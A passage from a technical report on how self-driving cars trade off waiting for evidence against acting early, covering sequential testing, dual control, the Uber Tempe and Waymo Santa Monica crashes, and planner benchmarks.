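| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

The signal is most valuable when the probability of a hazard is 1 percent, where the right action is least clear. It is less valuable at 50 percent, even though the hazard's existence is most uncertain there, because the car should slow anyway and the signal can only prevent an unnecessary stop.

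A signal that arrives after the last safe moment is useless, however accurate it is, and waiting for it can be very dangerous. If the car can't be sure of the timing, it should wait only if the signal is likely enough to come in time: at least 81 percent likely when the chance of a hazard is 5 percent, and at least 99 percent likely when that chance is 50 percent.

The table also assumes that a late response is no worse than an early one. If a hard stop is ten times as bad as slowing early, waiting for a timely signal has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the hazard's probability, so waiting is still better when p is below 10 percent. This supports systems that wait when a hazard is rare and in plain view. In the van example, the table leaves out a third option, easing off. If easing off carries a loss of 0.5 and guarantees that the signal comes in time, the car's expected loss with a 5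 percent hazard is 0.55, compared with 1 for slowing completely at once.

### How much evidence is enough

Real evidence usually accumulates gradually. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for this situation, which *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) credits as the first mathematical formulation of the problem. After each observation, the tester updates the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the observations so far would be under the first hypothesis than under the second. The tester accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio rises above an upper threshold, accepts the second if it falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise keeps observing. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

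Suppose a car is watching a pedestrian at the curb and takes ten camera readings a second. Each reading suggests either that the pedestrian is about to step out or that they aren't, and is right two times in three. A reading therefore doubles or halves the likelihood ratio. If the designers will accept a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless pedestrians and a miss for 0.1 percent of dangerous ones, Wald's formulas put the thresholds at about

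(1 − 0.001)/0.01 ≈ 100 and 0.001/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1/990.

The car brakes once "stepping out" readings lead by seven and dismisses the danger once the other readings lead by ten. It takes an average of 2.1 seconds to recognize a pedestrian who will step out and 3.0 seconds to clear one who won't. Every alarm rests on equally strong evidence, a ratio of 128, whether it took one second or four. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* points out that the time an optimal test takes gives no further information about which hypothesis is true.

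A strong ratio doesn't always mean a high probability. If only one pedestrian in a hundred steps out, a pedestrian who sets off the alarm has just a 56 percent chance of stepping out.

Wald's test has no deadline, but a car 40 m away has only the 2.4 seconds calculated earlier, or 4.1 if it eases off at once. In 2.4 seconds, the test correctly identifies 70 percent of the pedestrians who will step out and 46 percent of those who won't. In 4.1 seconds, those figures rise to 93 and 81 percent. If the car brakes hard whenever the test is still undecided at the last safe moment, it brakes unnecessarily for 54 percent of the pedestrians who won't step out, or 19 percent if it slows early.

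The theory of optimal stopping deals with deadlines directly. At each moment, the car compares acting now with waiting for another observation and then choosing as well as possible:

lowest expected cost now = min(cost of acting now, cost of waiting + expected lowest cost at the next moment).

Engineers solve this problem by working backwards from the deadline. At the last safe moment, the car can't observe again, so it must act or let the moment pass, depending on whether the probability is above or below the 1 percent calculated earlier. Before then, there is a range of probabilities in which it should keep watching. This range usually narrows as the deadline approaches and there is less left to learn. *Utility Maximizing Sequential Sensing Over a Finite Horizon* (2017) derives a rule of this kind, with two thresholds that depend on the time remaining, for a decision maker who inspects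 several channels in turn. Thresholds that move closer together over time also describe people's choices when they face a deadline or lose something by waiting, according to *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015).

Whether an autonomous system ever decides early depends on what its designers reward. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a statistical test that earns the same reward whenever it reaches its conclusion, up to a fixed deadline. When the data follow a normal distribution, the best such test never reaches its conclusion before the deadline, because a later observation could always reverse the result. A car that isn't penalized for braking late has the same incentive to wait.

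### Moving in order to see

Often the car has to act to get the evidence. In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed the theory of dual control, in which an action both steers the system and reveals something about it. The action that steers best may not be the one that reveals most, so a dual controller sometimes accepts a worse result now to make better decisions later.

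*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) solves a case in which the strength of the input's effect on the system is unknown and can be learned only by using the input. The optimal controller adds randomness to its actions until it has enough data, then acts as if its best estimate were true. Brainard's argument for a smaller step concerned a single decision, so it doesn't account for the value of experimenting when a controller will act many times.

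The useful experiment with the van may be to steer slightly away from it. By similar triangles, the distance at which a child just behind the van's far corner comes into view is roughly proportional to the gap between the car and the van. If the child appears 10 m ahead when the gap is 1 m, widening the gap to 1.5 m increases that distance to about 15 m, which is just enough to stop from 11 m/s. This is close to Salamon's recommendation to run tests at full speed, but the car has to slow if the oncoming lane isn't free.

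Creeping into a junction can reveal hidden traffic as well as another driver's intentions. In *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), a simulated car approaches a T-junction where parked trucks hide some of the oncoming traffic. It enters slowly, because its planner predicts that it will soon see enough to cross safely, and accelerates once the road is clear. A planner that did not account for what the car would see later always froze before the junction, because the area it predicted hidden traffic might reach kept growing.

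Probing can also mean speeding up. In a ramp merge simulated for *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, the car accelerates 0.8 seconds into the run to see how the other driver reacts. The driver yields, and the car merges ahead without braking. In a roundabout, the car tests whether a driver will let it across to its exit, and goes round again if the driver won't. In both tests, the car has a safe alternative if the other driver doesn't yield. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) notes that many dual controllers explore without any guarantee of safety, and its framework lets a robot explore only when doing so is provably safe, beneficial and within a set budget.

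A dual controller can seek information without a separate reward for doing so. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (Johnson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an off-road vehicle among hidden obstacles. Its controller samples possible versions of the unseen ground and predicts how much each candidate path would reveal. It reduces uncertainty only where this would help the vehicle reach its goal. The study compared it with a controller that assumed unseen ground was clear and one that knew the whole map, running each 100 times.

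| Controller, 400 candidate paths | Success off-road | Success in an alley |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes unseen ground is clear | 8% | 5% |
| Allows for what it will see | 84% | 91% |
| Knows the whole map | 94% | 97% |

In successful off-road runs, the visibility-aware controller took 9.1 percent longer than the controller with the map. In successful alley runs, it took 2.5 percent longer. More computing power made the overconfident controller worse. With 4,000 candidate paths instead of 400, it crashed every time because it found faster routes through ground it wrongly treated as clear.

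The remaining problem is when to stop investigating. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026), the planner tracks its "clarity" about how aggressive another driver is, defined as 1/(1 + the variance of its estimate). While clarity is low, the planner is penalized and keeps a larger safety margin. As the variance falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, clarity rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. Each equal amount of new evidence therefore adds less clarity, and the planner gradually shifts from probing to driving without a fixed stopping rule.

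The researchers removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed, using 2,880 simulated merges and crossings:

| Version | Collisions | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 5.6% | 78.4% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed caution | 0.5% | 86.7% | 7.9 s |
| Probing, without the adaptive margin | 2.1% | 88.2% | 6.2 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 0.9% | 92.9% | 5.6 s |

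The combined version was much faster than fixed caution but had slightly more collisions. In a separate comparison with rival planners, Wang and colleagues report that their planner had the lowest collision rate, though in lane merging it collided in 1.2 percent of 500 runs and the runner-up in 1.4 percent, a difference of one collision. Each simulation had only one other driver, whose character never changed. The planner also took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds to compute each decision, several times the tenth of a second it would have on the road.

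## Whether systems wait by choice or by construction: the Tempe crash

Every policy discussed so far depends on an estimate of the danger. In the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the software that set the speed received a very poor estimate. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then withheld braking for another second. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives enough detail to separate the delays Uber chose from those caused by how it had built the software.

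### What the software concluded, and when

The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s). It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It assigned the object a goal typical of that label, such as following its lane, and predicted its path from the goal and its tracking history, the positions it had occupied so far. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, although the software could extrapolate their movement as long as their label stayed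 the same.

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The table shows some of its outputs, along with the constant deceleration needed at each point to stop the car just short of her. The deceleration figures come from a simplified formula, speed² / (2 × distance), which ignores all delays. The distances in the first two rows are from the investigators, and the others come from adding up the distance traveled at the recorded speeds.

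| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | 46 m/s² |

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the pedestrian and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 m/s². By 1.2 seconds, it needed to brake at 8.4 m/s². Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², though police tests suggested that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road.

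Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". After each switch, the software had no history of the object's movement and predicted that it would stay put. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that the object would travel along the adjacent lane. Neither prediction put the object in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, with the woman partly in the car's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph before the impact only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

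### What the planner never received

The woman's positions were enough to predict the collision, even without a label for her. When the car first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the curb of the median. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from that curb. If she kept walking at the same speed, she would enter the car's lane about two and a half seconds later and be well inside it when the car arrived. Noisy measurements would have made this prediction less certain, but the software could still have assigned some probability to a collision.

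Discarding the history looks like a side effect of the architecture, because the software treated a relabelled object as a new object with no history. The NTSB report gives no safety or comfort reason for this, and it is hard to think of one. Discarding the history also did the most harm when the software was least certain what an object was, since the labels of those objects keep changing.

Passing on a single label caused a similar problem. Suppose a classifier gives a 60 percent probability that an object is a vehicle keeping to its lane and a 40 percent probability that it is a pedestrian crossing the road. If the planner receives only the word "vehicle", it behaves as it would if the first probability were 99 percent. In the earlier example, where a collision was counted as 100 times as bad as slowing completely, the car should have slowed once the probability of a hazard passed 1 percent.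 A planner that receives only the likelier of two labels can't respond until the probability passes 50 percent, however bad its designers rate a collision, so they have in effect chosen a threshold of 50 percent, possibly without discussing it.

The assumption that unknown objects stay put is harder to classify. Engineers may have had practical reasons for it, since a car that expected every unidentified object to move into the road would slow down constantly. But the assumption made the software less cautious about an object it couldn't identify than about one it had identified as a moving cyclist. A graded response to uncertainty would usually be more cautious about the unidentified object.

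Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered jaywalking. The company relied largely on the operators to deal with this hazard.

The software could have responded well without identifying the woman exactly. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) argues that research on driving perception mostly measures how uncertain a detection is, not whether resolving that uncertainty would change the plan. In Tempe, the car should have slowed for either a pedestrian or a cyclist, so telling them apart hardly mattered, but it mattered a great deal whether the object would keep moving to the right.

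### The second that Uber chose

When an object's predicted path crossed the car's, the software could respond by gradually adjusting the car's speed or steering. A separate emergency procedure took over when preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call jerk. The woman never triggered the gradual response because, until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted either that she would stay out of the car's path or that the car could steer around her.

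Uber's limits on braking and jerk reflected a judgement about how violently a test car should move. The trigger built on them had a weakness because the two procedures were separate. It compared the required braking with a fixed number, which did not change with the likelihood of the hazard or with whether the car was about to hit a person or a plastic post.

The emergency procedure began with what Uber called action suppression. For one second, the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. It was plainly weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from acting late. Auto GCAS also waits to avoid false alarms, but it acts while a recovery is still possible, whereas Uber's delay began only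 once the car could no longer avoid the collision within its own limits.

The car's own limits capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 45 mph and had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The software recognized the emergency well after that point.

After the one-second suppression period, the software would brake up to its limit if that would still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. An obstacle that stayed in the car's path would almost never trigger hard braking under this rule, because the braking needed to stop in time increases as the car gets closer. If the car needed to brake too hard at the start of the second, it would need to brake even harder at the end, unless the obstacle moved or the first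 estimate was wrong. In Tempe, the required braking rose from 8.4 to 46 m/s².

If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the limits on braking and jerk, it would still have hit the woman, but at about 30 mph instead of 39, with roughly 40 percent less impact energy. Uber's fear of false alarms might justify waiting while a hazard is doubtful, but it doesn't explain why the car should brake only gently for a hazard it still detects after a second of checking. The NTSB concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

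### The human backup, and the brakes Uber switched off

Uber accepted these limits because it had chosen to rely on the operator to step in. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. But the software gave no warning when suppression began, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

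The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving the curve before the crash site. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had begun replacing its two-person crews with single operators.

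Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot, whose inaction is a sign of trouble. Uber's operator instead had to back up a machine that usually drove without help, and people pay less attention when they have little to do. The operator's inaction was therefore very weak evidence of whether the hazard was real.

The SUV also came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Losing Volvo's braking was a side effect of combining the two systems, although Uber could have chosen to solve the problem before testing.

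Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. It avoided a collision in 17 cases, because slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British test centre recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and also found that a standard Volvo would avoid it or slow down considerably.

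The crash is therefore weak evidence against last-moment braking in general. Slowing gently 3.9 seconds before impact would easily have prevented it, but ordinary emergency braking only 1.4 seconds before impact would probably have saved the pedestrian too. Uber's car did neither, because nothing in its planner called for slowing early and its emergency procedure didn't brake hard even when it detected the danger.

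### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car would brake hard even if it could only make a crash less severe, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the new jerk limit and no suppression, a car that recognized the hazard as late as the Tempe car did would have hit the woman at about 22 mph.

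Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

When Uber ran the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software, the program identified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. From 88 m, braking at a constant 2.3 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time. This was the company's own simulation, and the NTSB notes that the new version contained other changes, so the simulation can't show how much each change helped. Still, better prediction alone would have let the car stop without emergency braking.

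Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies after it removed the suppression. That is encouraging, but the result applies only to speeds up to 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so it can wait to decide until an object is much closer and usually easier to identify. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit.

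### Passing probabilities instead of labels

Uber's system was not the only one to lose information between perception and planning. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) notes that most methods for predicting road users' movements used only the most probable label from the perception system. It introduced HAICU, a model that receives the probability of every label. When perception had mislabelled an object, HAICU predicted its movements better, with no loss of overall accuracy and no extra computation.

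Researchers took longer to find out whether this improved the driving. Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024) reported that clearly better predictions led to only minor differences in the car's plans. But that study put the car back in its recorded position at every step, so the effects of a bad plan couldn't build up.

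In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which the car's decisions affected what happened next. They paired the same planner with HAICU, with a nearly identical model never given label probabilities, and with a simple rule that assumes everyone keeps moving at their current velocity. The scores combine several measures of driving quality, and higher is better.

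| Source of predictions | Planning 3 s ahead | Planning 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model without label probabilities | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06, so only HAICU's lead over the similar model at eight seconds is clearly larger than chance would explain. The simulator's data contained no label probabilities, so HAICU couldn't use its main advantage during the driving tests. The experiment shows that a model trained with those probabilities led to better driving, but it doesn't test a car that passes them from its sensors to its planner.

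### How well calibrated are the predictions?

Calibration matters here because planners like this one use the predicted uncertainty directly to set how far the car stays from other road users. Suppose a planner must keep the car out of a circle that has a 95 percent chance of containing another road user, whose predicted position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. The circle's radius is then 2.45 m. If the true standard deviation is 2 m, that circle contains the road user only 53 percent of the time. If it is 0.5 m, the car stays farther away than it needs to.

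Shah and colleagues found that both learned models were underconfident, meaning they overstated their uncertainty. HAICU generally gave more probability than the other model did to what actually happened, but on the simulator's data it did no better on a standard measure of calibration error, where zero is perfect. Its error was 0.19 at three seconds, compared with 0.17 for the other model, and both had an error of 0.13 at eight seconds.

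The researchers then rescaled HAICU's uncertainty before passing it to the planner. Dividing the variance by four raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of an expert driver's, but reduced the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The overall score rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76, which could be due to chance. Multiplying the variance by three or more lowered the score to about 0.65. Rescaling the other model's uncertainty had no consistent effect on progress or safety margins, which suggests that a single correction factor can't fix predictions that are wrong in different ways in different situations.

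*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using recordings of real pedestrians. Planners succeeded more often when the predicted confidence levels were close to correct, but modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. With better-calibrated predictions, the planner sometimes took a longer detour or waited for pedestrians to pass. The study also found that a common way of training Gaussian trajectory predictors tends to make them overconfident or underconfident.

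### Systems that learn the whole task

Some companies now try to avoid the problem by training perception and planning together. In the recorded talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that the traditional interface between perception and planning loses critical information, and that carrying uncertainty through the whole system is very hard. Tesla instead uses one large neural network that takes in camera images and produces steering and acceleration. The network can also output objects and road boundaries, but it doesn't have to reduce the scene to a list of them before planning.

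Waymo keeps more structure. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception network that passes on both explicit objects and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, engineers used to decide which facts to record about each object. Now, when the network makes a poor driving decision in training, the correction also changes what perception passes on. If passing on doubt about a label would improve the driving, the network can learn to do so. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026) shows that the next stage uses those objects and embeddings to produce the car's actions and its predictions about other road users.

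Waymo also uses a separate layer of software to check each planned path. Explicit objects make these checks easier, but a checker that relied on them alone could lose the same information that Uber's planner lost.

With joint training, the system no longer has to choose a single label, but its probabilities may still be poor, and the decision about how long to wait changes hands. Elluswamy says engineers struggled to specify how early a car should brake, because the answer varies with the situation, so Tesla's network learns it largely from human driving. He shows a highway clip in which a car ahead starts to spin, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 m/s² before the other car has hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. The clip shows that a learned system can act early, but an example chosen by the company is weak evidence of how often it does. If the drivers in the training data rarely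 slow for some kind of hazard, the network will probably learn not to slow for it either, without anyone having weighed the consequences.

Researchers have proposed ways to estimate uncertainty from such networks. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many possible paths for the same scene and measures how much their speeds vary. If half the paths imply 11 m/s and half imply 5 m/s, the average is 8 m/s, but the standard deviation of 3 m/s shows the split. The paths could all have similar speeds and still be wrong, so this measure doesn't give the probability of harm. *SUPER-AD* (2025) argues that earlier attempts to make end-to-end planners account for uncertainty overlooked uncertainty in perception, and its method feeds that uncertainty to the planner as guidance.

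Outsiders know little about the calibration of the systems now on the road, and neither Waymo's account nor Elluswamy's talk gives any figures for it. The most relevant public evidence comes from NHTSA's investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The investigation began in October 2024, and NHTSA (2026) upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, but has not established how often the software fails in this way. A car that doesn't detect its loss of vision won't slow down in response, whichever policy its designers intended.

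## Whether fast reactions are enough when the hazard is hidden

The Tempe car detected a pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but failed to brake for her. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked hard as soon as a child came into view, but still hit her. The dispute over that crash is mostly about the car's speed before she came into view.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a crash near an elementary school. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear, dry conditions, a driverless Waymo Jaguar dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left and drove on at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site. Five vehicles were queuing at the stop sign in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last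 one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Jaguar hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

Police told Axios that the girl hit by a Waymo robotaxi near a school had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*).

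Both federal investigations appeared to still be open in early December 2026. NTSB has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and whether they keep to posted speed limits. Waymo has answered NHTSA's questions about how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits. NHTSA also opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but that query concerns school buses, not this crash, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

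### Waymo's attentive human

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a much worse injury.

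The model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Waymo (2022) introduced it as a benchmark for how well automated cars avoid crashes. The Robot Report explains that people brake or swerve because something surprises them, so the model times the response from when the surprise begins, and that the response time varies with how the situation develops. Waymo combines this with a model of the evasive manoeuvre and simulates the same conflict with the imaginary driver at the wheel. This is a harder standard than the average driver, since no real person is always attentive.

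A small difference in reaction time is enough to produce the difference between 14 and 6 mph. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the human starts only about 0.3 seconds later. In that time, a car doing 17 mph covers 2.3 m, which is most of the distance over which the Waymo car braked.

NIEON starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the conflict, including its speed, so that the comparison isolates the quality of the reaction. It isn't designed to judge how the car approached the hazard. Waymo's 14 mph figure therefore estimates what would happen if an attentive person had to react suddenly in a car already doing 17 mph past the queue. It provides no evidence about whether that person would have chosen 17 mph.

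In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon emeritus professor who specializes in automated vehicle safety, argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the car could see her get out and move forward, the hazard was not completely hidden.

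Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told KQED, in *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have caused a much more severe collision. Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because Riggs is describing how people commonly drive and Koopman is describing how they should.

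Waymo (2026) has since introduced a new benchmark, Reference Driver (ReD). It also models driving as minimizing surprise, but it can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids entering the conflict. A simulation in which ReD chose its own speed along the queue would address Koopman's objection much more directly than the January figure does.

### What careful drivers do before a hazard appears

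Koopman pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older ones but much worse safety records. Quick reflexes alone therefore don't make a driver safe. The comparison can't show how much of older drivers' advantage comes from anticipation, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as when and where they drive.

Driving researchers have studied anticipation more directly by tracking where people look. Near a truck parked just before a crosswalk, experienced drivers are more likely than novices to look towards the edge where a pedestrian could emerge. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites 2006 work by Fisher, Pollatsek and Pradhan on whether novices can learn to scan for such information. Training seems to improve where they look.

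Looking in the right place helps only if the driver also slows down or reacts sooner. When the European Commission's researchers added defensive drivers' gentle early braking to their models, they found fewer unpreventable crashes. Neither kind of study shows how fast a careful driver would pass a line of cars letting children out near a school, which is the speed needed to resolve the Santa Monica dispute.

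### How much slower would have been enough

Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to about 6, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started below √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before reaching the girl. At 15 mph, the limit in the zone that had just ended, it would have needed 89 percent of that distance to stop.

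This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the contact speed, which Waymo gives only as "under 6 mph". If it was 5 mph, a car starting at 16.2 mph would have been slow enough to stop before contact. The calculation also ignores the distance a car covers before its brakes engage. A slower car covers less of it, so it has more room to brake. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², the threshold rises to 16.3 mph.

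Slowing would also have changed the timing. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she was almost across. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping. A faster car might already have passed, but nobody could plan on that. Most of these simplifications exaggerate how much the car needed to slow.

Under the same assumptions, the girl was 7.4 m ahead of the car when she appeared. Waymo's two contact speeds then imply a reaction delay of about 0.5 seconds for the automated car and 0.8 seconds for the attentive human driver.

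| Approach speed | Contact speed, automated car's reaction | Contact speed, attentive human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

The top row supports Riggs. At the speed limit, even the automated car's quick reaction would have done little to protect the girl. But a person with slower reactions who approached at 13 mph would have avoided the collision that the Waymo car only made less severe. The half-second delay is a guess, but using 0.3 or 0.7 seconds instead changes the speed from which the person could stop in time by only about half a mile per hour.

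Whether the car should have slowed depends on how likely a child was to run out, as it did for the double-parked van. The evidence that one might was unusually strong. According to NHTSA, there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the car had just been to the school. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph would have added about 0.7 seconds over 40 m.

### Which hidden hazards a fast reaction can avoid

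One crash can't show how often a quick reaction is enough. Recorded driving doesn't help much either, because encounters with hidden hazards are rare. When Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 recordings from Waymo's public dataset with a simulated car, they found only three suitable conflicts, so they built OnCue, which inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic.

OnCue starts with a reference car that follows the recorded route and responds to the recorded traffic, but not to the inserted hazard. The researchers choose where the hazard would hit this car and how long before that it should come into view. The software then works backwards to find where the hazard must first become visible, and a hidden starting point from which it can reach that place and the collision point on time. A neural network fills in realistic movement. For each type of hazard, at least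 90 percent of the valid results met both times to within 0.2 seconds.

The software next tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, all beginning when the hazard appears. If at least one is safe, it labels the encounter "Reactive". If none is, it checks whether the car could have escaped by acting earlier, at the moment it would have seen the hazard if the vehicles blocking its view had been transparent. If so, it labels the encounter "Anticipatory". The search uses full knowledge of how everyone will move, so a real planner might fail to find some of the escapes.

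The label also depends on how fast the reference car is going. When the researchers cut its desired speed by a fifth, about half of the Anticipatory encounters with pedestrians and cyclists became Reactive. Speed also mattered in the case of the girl in Santa Monica. By the figures above, braking alone could have prevented the collision if the car had been travelling at 15 mph, but not at 17.

Ma and colleagues then ran five planners through 644 tests in which each planner's decisions affected what happened next. Of these, 484 were Reactive, 145 were Anticipatory, and in 15 the search had found no safe response at all. Three of the planners were versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the speed it wants and the gap ahead:

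- The basic version responded only to traffic it could see.
- The slow version aimed for 30 percent of the normal speed everywhere.
- The occlusion-aware version imagined hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes and braked for them, somewhat like Nyberg and colleagues' planner at the hill crest.

The fourth planner, PDM-Closed, simulates several candidate paths and picks the one with the best score. The fifth, LatentDriver, is a neural network trained on recorded driving. The table gives the share of tests in which each planner hit the hazard. It also gives how far each planner drove in four seconds when the researchers removed the pedestrian from the Anticipatory pedestrian tests.

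| Planner | Pedestrian, Reactive | Pedestrian, Anticipatory | Cyclist, Anticipatory | Vehicle, Anticipatory | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40.9 m |
| Slow | 0.2% | 11.6% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 23.9 m |
| Occlusion-aware | 0.4% | 23.7% | 32.6% | 16.0% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed | 26.0% | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.4% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver | 69.7% | 73.9% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 45.6 m |

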